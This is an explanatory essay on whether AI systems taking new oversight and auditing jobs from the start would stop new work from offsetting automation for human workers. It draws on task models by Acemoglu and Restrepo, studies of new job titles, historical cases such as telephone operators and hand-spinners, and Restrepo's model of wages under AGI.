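# When AI fills new oversight and auditing jobs from the start

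## How new work has absorbed displaced workers

Since the late eighteenth century, automation has shrunk or eliminated many occupations, from hand-spinning to telephone switching, and has repeatedly raised fears of lasting mass unemployment. Those fears mostly did not come true, because new kinds of work appeared and people took them up. Many economists expect the same to happen with artificial intelligence (AI), and some expect AI itself to create the new jobs. Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, predicted on Labor Day 2026 that people will always have work keeping AI agents on track. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

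Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims clerks with AI agents. The agents make mistakes, some of them expensive, so the company creates a new job auditing them. The auditor compares a weekly sample of decided claims with the policy and reports any errors. In earlier rounds of automation, a person would have got this job, perhaps even a former clerk. This company gives it to another AI system, which does it better than a clerk would from the first day. If most companies did the same, automation would no longer create enough new work for people to make up for the work it removes, and fewer people would be in a position to notice when AI goes wrong. Whether this will happen is an open question, and those who expect it won't are relying largely on history.

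### Tasks, jobs and advantage

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks rather than jobs. A task is a unit of work that goes into producing something, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the example of making a shirt, which involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and selling. For each task, the producer can use either people or capital, which here includes machines and software. Demand for labor falls when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect) and rises when new tasks appear that people do (the reinstatement effect). *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (NBER, 2019) gives the internet as an example of both effects, because companies needed fewer librarians and began to hire web page designers and search engine optimizers.

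The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. A firm that adds 100 dollars of value and pays 60 of them in wages has a labor share of 60 percent. Suppose it automates, and its output rises to 120 dollars while its labor share falls to 45 percent. Its wage bill is now 54 dollars, so workers as a group earn less even though the firm produces more. If output had risen to 150 dollars with the same fall in the labor share, the wage bill would have risen to 67.50. Automation can therefore raise or lower the demand for labor, depending on how much it adds to output, but in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework it always lowers the labor share of the industry that automates.

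A new task is one that did not exist before a change in technology or organization. The insurer's weekly audit is a new task automated from the start. The company gives it to AI as soon as it exists, so it never becomes a person's job.

Whether people get a new task depends on who is better at it, which can mean having either an absolute or a comparative advantage. Suppose two people work in an office. In an hour, Ana can check 10 files or write 5 letters, and Ben can check 2 files or write 4 letters. Ana has an absolute advantage in both tasks because she does each one faster. But in the time she takes to write a letter, she could check two files, while Ben could check only half a file in the time he takes to write one. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in letters, because he gives up less file checking for each letter. If both split an eight-hour day evenly between the tasks,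 they check 48 files and write 36 letters. If Ben writes letters all day and Ana writes only the remaining four, she has time to check 72 files, so the office gets 24 more files checked with the same number of letters. Ben's work is useful even though he is slower at both tasks, but this doesn't determine how much anyone would pay him for it.

### What the overseers of AI do all day

Oversight work means testing, monitoring, reviewing and correcting AI systems and what they produce. Before a system goes into use, testers write inputs meant to make it fail and record how it responds. Once it is running, reviewers spend much of their time reading logs of what the agents did and cases that an automatic monitor has flagged. They also approve or refuse actions that need a sign-off, and trace errors such as a wrong payment back to the step that caused them. The repairs that follow include changing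 an instruction, narrowing a permission or adding a test to catch the same fault if it recurs.

An audit is a more formal examination of a system or organization against a stated standard, usually by someone independent of it. Auditors agree on the scope, ask for records and access, draw samples, redo part of the work, interview the staff and write up findings that other people will rely on. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, work more like laboratory scientists. A researcher might suspect that a model overstates how much of a task it has finished, build a set of tasks where overstatement is easy to detect, train several versions of the model in different ways, and compare their reports with what they did. Researchers spend most of the day writing code, dealing with failed runs and reading outputs.

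All of this oversight and auditing work is skilled and much of it is recent, so it is a fair example of the kind of work that has absorbed displaced workers before.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred how tasks moved between people and machines from the labor shares of US private-sector industries, because no statistical office records these shifts. They reasoned that, in competitive markets, an industry's labor share can change only if the price of labor relative to capital changes or if the division of tasks between people and capital changes. They estimated the price effect from data on wages and capital costs, using an earlier estimate of how readily industries swap capital for labor, and subtracted it from the change in labor share. They attributed the remainder to changes in the division of tasks. They averaged each industry's remainder over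 five years, counting it as displacement if it lowered the labor share and as reinstatement if it raised it. They then added up the industries to estimate how much each effect changed the total wage bill per head of population each year.

| Average per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Contribution of productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
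| Growth of the wage bill per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |

In the four decades after the Second World War, automation displaced a good deal of labor, but new tasks for people (or something with the same effect on labor shares) offset nearly all of it. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down. The gap between them, 0.35 percent a year, reduced the demand for labor by about 10 percent over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone ran at about 1.1 percent a year, or some 30 percent over the period. Slower productivity growth accounted for the rest of the slowdown in labor demand, and the wage bill per head hardly grew after 2000.

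When American farming mechanized, growth in industrial work strongly offset the displacement of farm labor. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced hand labor, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Over the same period the economy was shifting towards industry, where the labor share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo take that rise as a sign of new labor-intensive jobs, and they find no similarly strong offset in recent decades.

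The figures are residuals, so they include whatever the method leaves out. Moving work abroad lowers an industry's labor share much as automation does, and so could employers' growing power over wages or sellers' growing power over prices. When an industry automates and creates new tasks within the same five years, the figures capture only the difference, so both effects are probably larger than the table shows. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their interpretation of the residuals against other data for 1987–2017. Industries with more robots and more routine jobs had shifted further against labor, while those with more new job titles and new occupations had shifted towards it. Allowing for offshoring did not change the relationship. These results are decent evidence for the direction of each effect, but weaker evidence for its precise size.

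### Counting new job titles

A more direct approach is to look for jobs that did not exist before. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) uses the economist Jeffrey Lin's data on new job titles within some 330 US occupations. In 2000, for instance, about 70 percent of computer software developers held titles that were new. Occupations whose share of new titles was ten percentage points higher at the start of a decade grew about 5 percent more during it. Total US employment grew by 17.5 percent between 1980 and 2007. The extra growth of occupations with new titles, compared with those that had none, accounts for about half of that, or 8.8 percentage points.

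This "half" counts everyone who joined a fast-growing occupation, including workers with old titles, so it is not the share of added workers who held new titles. It also does not show that the new titles caused the growth, since high demand for an occupation will lead to both more hiring and more specialization.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) goes back much further. The US census asks people to describe their occupation in their own words, and the Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 titles to help its coders sort the answers. When coders keep meeting a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is common and distinct enough to add. The researchers compared successive editions of the index, leaving out rewordings of existing titles, to date when each kind of work appeared. "Airplane designer" entered in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist"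 in 2000, "Sommelier" in 2010 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. As the sommelier example suggests, plenty of new work comes largely from rising incomes and changing tastes and owes little to new technology.

"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. Up to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Afterwards it moved mainly to well-paid professional work and, for people without a college education, to low-paid services. The paper also compares the texts of US patents with descriptions of occupations, to separate inventions that make an occupation's product better or more varied from inventions that do its tasks. Both kinds tended to reach the same occupations,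 but new titles appeared where the first kind was common. Inventions that only took over existing tasks did not bring new titles, so automation alone cannot be counted on to create replacement jobs.

The 60 percent is best taken as a rough upper figure. The public census files do not show how many people hold each detailed title, so the team assumed that if a tenth of an occupation's titles were new, a tenth of its workers were in new work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, instead uses what individual workers wrote on their survey forms. It finds that 18.3 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three for the same years. New titles apparently take decades to attract many workers, so the overstatement should be worst for recent titles and milder for those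 of the 1940s and 1950s. Even by the lower count, nearly a fifth of the workforce held jobs that were not in the index fifty years earlier.

Workers in new jobs earn about 17 percent more than others on average, according to the 2026 study, but most of that gap exists because new work clusters in well-paid occupations. Among people of similar education and age in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap is about 1.8 percent. It is larger for jobs tied to a new technology (3.8 percent) and largest for the newest jobs, at 4.7 percent for titles introduced after 2000, compared with 1.6 percent for those from 1980–2000 and nothing for those from the 1970s. Autor and his co-authors attribute this premium to scarcity, since few people can do the new work at first, and say it fades as more people learn. They can't rule out that the people who go into new work would have earned more anyway,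 although workers who had been in new work in 1940 were still earning somewhat more in 1950, even after allowing for their 1940 wages. On their account, new work protects labor because it keeps creating demand for expertise that only a few people have. A task that AI does from the start would create no such demand for human expertise.

### Who got the new jobs, and when

An economy can replace every job it loses without displaced workers getting the new ones. New work goes disproportionately to the young and the educated, as Autor and colleagues found for both 1950 and the present, and workers aged 55 to 64 are the least likely to hold it. It also tends to go to people who have had it before. Of the workers in new jobs in 1940, 19 percent were in new jobs again in 1950, compared with about 7 percent of those in older lines of work. There is some counterevidence from counties where the US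 government paid for large factories during the Second World War. People who already lived and worked there were more likely to end up in new jobs, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

Telephone operators are the best-documented case of a single machine removing a single job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in one American city after another. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) uses this staggered change to compare cities before and after the switch. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators dropped by 50 to 80 percent. Yet the employment rate of young women in those cities did not fall, because the next cohorts became typists and secretaries or went to work in restaurants. Women who were already operators when the machines arrived did worse. Ten years later, they were about 4 percentage points less likely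 to be working than similar operators in cities without the change, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations. Typing and restaurant work already existed, and businesses found more uses for workers who had become easier to hire, so some of what looks like reinstatement is growth in existing occupations.

The economic historian Hillary Vipond used the censuses of 1851 to 1911 to study English bootmaking as sewing machines and factories took over the trade. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged, according to her abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs. The old craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. Nearly half of the new jobs were in two counties, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics, which reported on a talk by Vipond.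 She believes the older men kept their jobs because the change was slow.

New work did not quickly absorb Britain's hand-spinners. Around 1770, spinning yarn at home employed about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women, or 8 percent of the population. Machines took over the work within a few decades. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* reconstructs the outcome without unemployment statistics, using more than 200 written sources, chiefly travellers' surveys and parishes' answers to an 1834 government inquiry. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. The factories did hire, but in 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s, some sixty years after the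 first machines.

Schneider's evidence is qualitative, and he does not claim to know how many women were out of work. He also calls the case atypical, because the occupation was so large and output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold. But people who worry about AI expect it to share both features, so this case may be more instructive here than a typical one.

### Whether it has to happen again

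In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked what he called the "theory of the Lump of Labour", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. The classic argument against it is that productivity makes people richer, richer people want more things, and somebody has to make them. Autor and colleagues, who are not pessimistic about new work, think this argument is not certain to hold, since people may want more goods without wanting more human labor to make them. Demand for labor keeps up with productivity only if the labor share holds steady, and in the United States it has dropped by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s.

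In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that engines had made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo responded in a 2016 paper that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. This fits the past two centuries well. The railways, for example, needed engineers, conductors and back-office clerks, and no machine could do those jobs. But Acemoglu and Restrepo assume this advantage in their formal model, and even then a low enough cost of capital relative to wages leads to the automation of everything. In their 2019 paper, they reject both the claim that human work is about to end and the presumption that technology always favors labor.

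The historical data also omit tasks like the insurer's audit. The census index is based on the occupations people report, so it never includes a task that a machine did from the first day. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but state that they cannot measure them. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention such tasks in a footnote, with automated detection as the example, but use the term "new tasks" only for those that suit people. Both choices are reasonable for studying what happened to workers, but they mean that nobody knows what fraction of all new tasks people used to get, only that until about 1987 they got enough to offset the losses.

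In a newer US Census Bureau survey, 11 percent of firms using AI said it had introduced a task no one had been doing, slightly more than the 10 percent that said it had taken over an employee's task. Noah Smith cites the survey as a hopeful sign on his blog Noahpinion, but the answer, as he quotes it, also doesn't specify whether a person or the AI does the new task.

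## What changes when AI takes a new task from the start

New tasks make up for automated ones only if people do them. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their model of automation that people will. Without that assumption, new work can keep appearing while workers' share of income falls, although their pay may still rise.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo model the tasks in an economy as a line along which people's advantage over machines grows. The line runs from N − 1 to N, where N is the newest and most complex task, so its length is always 1. Machines can do any task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. If N is 10 and I is 9.4, machines do the tasks from 9 to 9.4 and people do those from 9.4 to 10.

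Automation raises I. If I moves from 9.4 to 9.45, the share of tasks done by people falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Creating new tasks raises N. If N then moves from 10 to 10.05, people gain 0.05 at the top of the line and the same quantity of old machine tasks drops off the bottom, so people's share returns to 0.6. The old tasks drop out because they no longer fit with the rest of production. A nineteenth-century bookkeeping method, for instance, has no place in a computerized office.

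The labor share depends on how many of the tasks people do and on how expensive people are compared with capital:

labor share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ)]

Γ (gamma) is the fraction of tasks that people do, adjusted for differences in productivity. The wage divided by workers' productivity is w, and the cost of renting capital divided by capital's productivity is r. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another. When σ is exactly 1, the term with r and w equals 1 whatever the wage is, Γ equals N − I, and the formula shrinks to:

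labor share = N − I

Estimates of σ are a little below 1, and Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 in their calculations, but the simple version is still a fair guide. Suppose people do 60 percent of tasks and w equals r, so the labor share is 60 percent. With σ at 0.8, doubling w relative to r would raise the labor share only to about 63 percent. Moving a twentieth of all tasks from people to machines would lower it from 60 to 55 percent.

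### The assumption that new tasks suit people

The model's optimistic result comes from the order of tasks along the line. In the 2016 version, machines are equally productive at every task they can do, while people's productivity rises by a constant percentage with each step up the line. Each newer task therefore suits people better than the one before, which is also the source of the model's long-run growth. This assumption formalizes Acemoglu and Restrepo's reply to Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. Leontief told the *New York Times* in 1983 that he did not see how new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job.

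New tasks that suit machines, which the 2019 paper covers only in a footnote, fall on the machines' side of I as soon as they exist. They can make the economy more productive, but they don't increase N − I.

In *Technological Unemployment*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2021) objects to taking people's advantage for granted. He calls this the superiority assumption and finds it behind most of the standard reasons for expecting work to last. Growing incomes raise the demand for goods, and changing tastes create demand for new ones, but this becomes demand for workers only if people are the cheapest way to produce them. As a hint of what may come, he notes that AT&T, the most valuable US company in 1964, had 758,611 employees, while Microsoft, the most valuable in 2019, had 131,000. His logical point does not depend on this comparison, which is weak evidence because a company can buy in much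 of its work from suppliers and two companies are a poor guide to employment in the whole economy.

*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compares the wages and hours of 500 groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016, grouped by education, age, gender, race and whether they were born in the country. Where a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its wages rose by 8.5 percent relative to other groups and its hours of work per person by 26 percent. Where automation took 10 percent of a group's tasks, relative wages fell by 12 percent and hours by 8.2 percent. These are differences between groups, so they don't show what would happen if new tasks stopped reaching people altogether, but they suggest that employment would be affected at least as much as wages.

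Less educated workers might also lose work that would have reached them later. In the 2016 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that occupations with many new job titles started out with highly educated workers, and that average schooling in them fell over the following decades. They suggest that new tasks become standardized with time, which opens them to people with less training. If AI does a task from the start, skilled workers never do it, and it can't later pass from them to less educated workers.

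### When AI takes some of the new tasks

The simple version of the formula shows what happens without the assumption. The numbers below are invented, and Acemoglu and Restrepo do not make this calculation.

Let the labor share start at 60 percent. In each round, machines take over existing tasks worth a = 5 percentage points, and new tasks worth n = 5 points appear, replacing the same quantity of old machine tasks. AI takes a fraction b of the new tasks at once, and people get the rest. The labor share then changes in each round by:

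−a + (1 − b)n

| Fraction of new tasks that AI takes (b) | Change in labor share per round | Labor share after four rounds | New tasks needed per round to keep the share steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | −2.5 points | 50% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | −4 points | 44% | 25 points |
| 1 | −5 points | 40% | no amount is enough |

The last column comes from setting the change in labor's share to zero, which gives n = a / (1 − b). When AI takes four out of every five new tasks, the economy needs five times as many new tasks to keep labor's share constant as it would if AI took none. In this example, that means replacing a quarter of all tasks every round. Creating new tasks faster could in principle make up for a high b, but the required rate climbs steeply as b approaches 1.

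The tasks that AI takes from the start do not themselves lower the labor share here. Each one replaces an older task that a machine was already doing. The share falls because ordinary automation continues and less new work comes in to offset it. Acemoglu and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion about better machines for tasks that are already automated: these always raise the demand for labor, because they add to output and take nothing away from people. The insurer's AI auditor could have the same effect. If it makes policies cheaper and more people buy them, the company may need more sales staff, provided that it still uses people to sell. (If old tasks did not drop out when new ones arrived, AI's new tasks would dilute labor's share as well, so the example is on the mild side.)

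Acemoglu and Restrepo's historical estimates infer reinstatement from rising labor shares, so they correspond to (1 − b)n in the example, the new tasks that went to people. This measure was about a quarter lower after 1987 than before. The economy may have been creating fewer new tasks, or machines may have been taking a quarter of them, and industry labor shares don't show which.

### A smaller share can still be more money

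Suppose b is 1 and the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent over two rounds, while output grows by 30 percent. For every 100 dollars of original output, workers used to receive 60 dollars and now receive 65, so total wages have risen by about 8 percent. Any output growth above 20 percent would have raised them. As the labor share falls further, output must grow more to keep total wages at their original level. It must reach 1.5 times its original level when the share is 40 percent, and six times when the share is 10 percent.

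Workers therefore have an interest in automation working well. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that brilliant technologies threaten wages less than "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are just cheap enough to replace people but add little to output. An AI system that does new work much better than a person would is a brilliant technology, and the more it adds to output, the better the chance that the remaining human tasks pay more.

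In the 2016 model, automation raises wages in the long run, even as it lowers the labor share and employment. Automation at first raises the return on capital, so people save and invest more until the return falls back to its old level. From then on, the whole productivity gain goes to workers, because labor is the one input that the economy can't easily produce more of. This holds only as long as people keep some of the tasks, and workers gain nothing if AI can supply labor too.

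### Whether cheaper labor brings the work back

In the worked example, a and n are fixed, but in a real economy they would respond to wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2016 paper has a theory of how. A fixed number of scientists can either automate existing tasks or create new ones for people, and they choose whichever is more profitable. The profit from automating a task depends on how much cheaper capital is than labor for that task. After a burst of automation, fewer tasks are left for people, labor gets cheaper relative to what it produces, and automating the next task saves less. Some scientists then switch to creating tasks that use the cheaper labor. If the burst was random, employment and the labor share eventually return to their old levels.

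When automating tasks becomes permanently easier relative to creating new ones, the same force offsets only part of the change, and the economy settles at a lower labor share and lower employment than before. When capital is cheap enough relative to wages, the force fails completely. If capital in a fully automated economy would earn a higher return than savers need to keep investing, the economy can end up automating every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the "horse equilibrium", after Leontief. Output keeps growing because people keep adding machines, and the labor share is zero.

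The correction also depends on how patents work. In the main version of the model, a firm that automates a task has to compensate the owner of the method it replaces, so it gains only the cost saving, which is small when labor is cheap. Many other growth models leave out this compensation. When Acemoglu and Restrepo remove it, the inventor collects all the profits from the task, cheap labor no longer discourages automation in the same way, and the economy drifts towards an extreme in which either machines or people do everything. They can restore a stable balance by assuming that automation gets much harder as it approaches the newest tasks.

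The assumption that new tasks are hard to automate is reasonable for industrial robots, since engineers have to design a robot's work around an established routine. It is less reasonable for an AI agent that can start on a new task from written instructions. Where AI takes a task from the start, the task's newness has not prevented automation.

Susskind further objects that horses also became cheaper when engines replaced them, so by the model's logic someone should have had a reason to invent new tasks for them. Nobody found any on a comparable scale, because there was nothing left that horses did better than machines at any realistic price. He grants that people today are nowhere near this position, but he worries that they get closer to it as machines take on more kinds of task, and that the incentive to invent work for people weakens.

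The incentive might fail in the insurance company example. Suppose the wages of former claims clerks fall by half, and the company is designing a new check on its AI agents. It has a reason to design the check around clerks only if they now cost less than another AI system for the same quality of work. If the AI is still cheaper, the fall in wages doesn't change who gets the job. The inventor of the check earns a profit whether clerks or an AI system does the work.

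AI therefore probably weakens the correction. If it makes automation permanently easier, Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts a lower labor share, and a high b would lower it further. But even if AI is better at most new tasks, the correction only requires inventors to find enough tasks for which people are the cheaper choice, and there should be more of those as wages fall. Susskind's *What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that comparative advantage leaves people some tasks even when machines are more productive at everything, though he adds that the pay may not be enough to live on.

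### Earlier versions of the worry

Leontief doubted that new industries would need enough workers. Later writers gave a more specific reason, that AI might be able to do whatever the new industries needed. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz compared two positions on AI and jobs at a conference in Washington. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2018) describes one camp that sees AI as the latest wave of automation, painful in the short run but bound to create new jobs. The other camp expects AI to replace people in thinking, which it regards as the last area where they have a comparative advantage over machines. Korinek and Stiglitz note that AI had clearly not reached that point in 2018. They call the first camp pessimists and the second optimists, based on what each expects of the technology.

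Their formal work from the previous year shows what an economy looks like when AI can do any task. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, add a supply of machine labor that is a perfect substitute for human labor. Output depends on capital and on the sum of the two kinds of labor:

Y = F(K, H + M)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labor and M is machine labor. People have no special advantage in new tasks, or in any others, so this resembles the worked example where b = 1. Adding a unit of machine labor raises output by what that unit earns. It also makes labor more plentiful relative to capital, which lowers wages and raises the return on capital. The owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose.

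In the long run, the effect on workers depends on whether other inputs are scarce. If the economy can produce more of every input, capital grows along with machine labor and the human wage may end up where it started, while the human share of income shrinks towards zero. If production also needs land or another resource in fixed supply, the owners of that resource take the gains and real wages fall. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the government can tax these owners without discouraging production, because the amount of land is fixed, and use the money to compensate workers. So workers don't have to end up poorer, even if AI can replace human labor completely.

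They also discuss a version of the self-correcting force, from research going back to the 1960s. As labor's share of costs shrinks, inventors gain less from replacing workers and more from saving on capital. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would be enough, because shortly before machines can fully replace people, the remaining savings on wages may be large enough to justify the last step.

In a passage quoted by Park and Tegmark (2023) in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, the philosopher Aaron James recalls that in the old days a new job eventually came along for every job destroyed. In his scenario, learning machines "race ahead and do the new tasks as well", and many people in their prime stop looking for work. James says this might happen in due course but doesn't estimate how likely it is. He thinks a credible chance is enough reason to act, and in his chapter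 *Planning for Mass Unemployment* he compares a basic income to a fire extinguisher, which people buy before there is a fire. Park and Tegmark take the scenario further and expect people without economic value to lose political bargaining power too, which is part of the argument about gradual disempowerment.

### Two models from 2026

None of these earlier writers says how strong reinstatement would have to be to prevent the outcome they fear. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, treats its strength as a variable. Chen's model is a stress test of very fast AI adoption, not a forecast. Three things move the labor share in it: AI displaces workers, new tasks reinstate them, and a feedback loop runs through consumer spending. When workers earn less, they buy less, which shrinks firms' profit margins and leads firms to automate more to cut costs.

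Chen distinguishes three outcomes. If reinstatement is always faster than displacement, the labor share never falls. If displacement is faster but AI's capabilities grow slowly enough, the share declines to a new stable level. If capabilities grow faster than a certain threshold, the feedback drives the share to zero unless the government steps in. Stronger reinstatement raises that threshold.

The three outcomes make sense as possibilities, but the proof outline in the paper's main text does not support the threshold. The outline's stability condition has its signs reversed. Taken literally, it implies that faster displacement would make the labor share more stable and stronger reinstatement would make it less stable. Chen leaves the full derivation to an appendix. The model is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for locating the threshold.

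Chen leaves out one of those quantities, b. The model counts AI oversight, prompt engineering and human checking among the new tasks that need human labor. It also assumes that better AI leads to more new tasks, with diminishing returns. Suppose that the number of new tasks doubles whenever AI's capability quadruples, which fits this assumption. If AI initially takes none of the new tasks but takes 80 percent of them after its capability has quadrupled, the number left for people falls from 100 to 40, even as the total rises from 100 to 200. Reinstatement can therefore weaken as AI improves, whereas in Chen's version it always strengthens.

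Chen caps the share of tasks that can eventually be automated at between 40 and 80 percent. Adoption is never complete, so in the middle case AI does about 48 percent of tasks, which would leave people a good deal of work. But the range relies on studies from 2017 and 2023 of existing occupations, and the 2023 study assessed the language models of its time. Neither is much of a guide to how well AI will do tasks that don't exist yet.

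*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates many households and tracks who owns what. Its index of the share of tasks that capital performs combines displacement and reinstatement, so it can't show whether capital's share is high because machines took over old tasks or because they got the new ones. The simulation is more useful for studying who receives the income that workers no longer get. When it models a country that imports its AI, foreign owners end up with about 70 percent of the capital stock, even when the fees for using the AI stay at roughly an eighth of output. New tasks in such a country could employ neither its workers nor much of its own capital.

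Chen's paper also considers how a fall in the labor share would first become visible. Firms can lay people off, pay them less, or never create a position. Chen expects the last of these to come first and to be the hardest to detect. Layoffs appear in unemployment claims and pay cuts in wage data, but a position that was never created shows up only as a shortage of job advertisements, and only after a delay. Official figures would include the insurer's dismissed claims clerks but not the auditing job it never advertised.

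## What people earn when AI is better at every task

Economists make a strong case that a person's work on the insurer's audit is still worth paying for, even if an AI system can do it better than anyone. AI systems run on compute, meaning chips and the electricity that powers them, and the supply is limited. An hour of chip time used to audit claims can't also be used to design drugs. A person who does the audit frees that hour for other work, which is why the company has a reason to pay her.

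Suppose the auditor could also answer customers' letters. An AI system would need 50 chip-hours (50 chips running for an hour, for example) to match a day of her auditing and 5 to match a day of her letter-writing. These numbers allow for the AI's greater speed and accuracy. The company should keep her on audits because that saves ten times as much compute. The reasoning is the same as for Ana and Ben's office, with chip-hours in place of Ana's time.

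People will therefore have some paid work as long as compute is scarce and they can save some of it. But nobody has a reason to pay the auditor more for a day than the price of 50 chip-hours. She could also lose that particular job. If a better program does the audit in 4 chip-hours, she saves more compute by answering letters, and the most she can earn in a day drops from the price of 50 chip-hours to the price of 5.

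### Restrepo's model

Acemoglu's co-author on the task model, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where this reasoning leads in the long run. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which he defines as knowing how to do every valuable kind of work with a finite quantity of compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. People and compute can each do any kind of work, and their contributions add up:

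work done = L + Q / α

L is the number of days people work, Q is the compute used, and α (alpha) is the compute needed to match one person's day of work. If α is 50 chip-hours, one day of an auditor's work and 100 chip-hours together produce three days' worth of audits. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, but α may still be too high for automation to be worthwhile. For example, an AI therapist as good as the best human ones might be possible but use too much compute.

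Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth because output can't keep rising unless the quantity of this work rises too, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. His main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, while it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

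This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which would have AI and people each specialize. Suppose every program needs one inspection before anyone can use it. People do 100 inspections a day, and AI writes the programs. Specialization works well when there is only enough compute to write 100 programs a day. Once there is enough for 10,000, it would leave 9,900 programs uninspected every day. If an inspection takes as much compute as writing a program, AI can instead write 5,050 programs and inspect 4,950 of them. People inspect the other 100, and the economy has 5,050 usable programs a day instead of 100.

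People in this example still specialize in inspection, but they now do about 2 percent of all inspection. Restrepo points out that the economist David Ricardo's original example of trade between two countries implied only that at least one of them specializes. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price.

In *Discussion*, their comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) show that output can grow without limit even if AI can't do every task, as long as it can do a large enough subset. They give the example of athletes, whose work matters to spectators because people do it. Some work that only people can do may therefore survive without holding back growth, though the people who do it may not share much in that growth.

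### Wages that stop following growth

Once compute does part of every bottleneck task, people and compute no longer multiply each other's productivity. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes:

output = A × (compute + human work measured in compute)

A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A new data center adds to output but doesn't make an hour of human work any more valuable. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replace her in whichever task requires the most. Some supplementary work isn't automated because enough people already do it to keep wages below the cost of the compute that would replace them. If wages were higher, automating the work would be worthwhile.

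Suppose human work is equivalent to 60 units of compute and the economy has 40 units of actual compute. Workers then receive 60 percent of income. When compute grows to 5,940 units, their share falls to 1 percent, even though their wages have not changed. As compute keeps growing, their share approaches zero.

This limit may be a long way off. Restrepo estimates the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, and that of one human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Even by the low estimate, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of all those computers. (The *Fortune* article *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains, but that is the high estimate for one.) Brain capacity is only a rough guide to the compute needed to do a person's job, because the job could need far less.

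The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the paper in a podcast episode, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* They doubt that one can infer much about the next hundred years from a result about the infinite future. Benzell thinks it more than 90 percent likely that labor's share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, to somewhere between 5 and 20 percent, but less than 10 percent likely that it will fall below 1 percent.

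### The ceiling on an auditor's pay

A company would pay the auditor at most the price of the chip-hours needed to replace her. If replacing her takes 50 chip-hours a day, that is $100 a day when a chip-hour costs $2 and $25 a day when it costs $0.50.

Actual prices have not been falling like that. The financial news site EconoTimes reported that customers were paying about $2.74 an hour in mid-October for Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip (*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At that price, the auditor's ceiling would be $137. Newer chips cost more, with the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November (*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). But a newer chip also does more in an hour, so an audit would take fewer hours.

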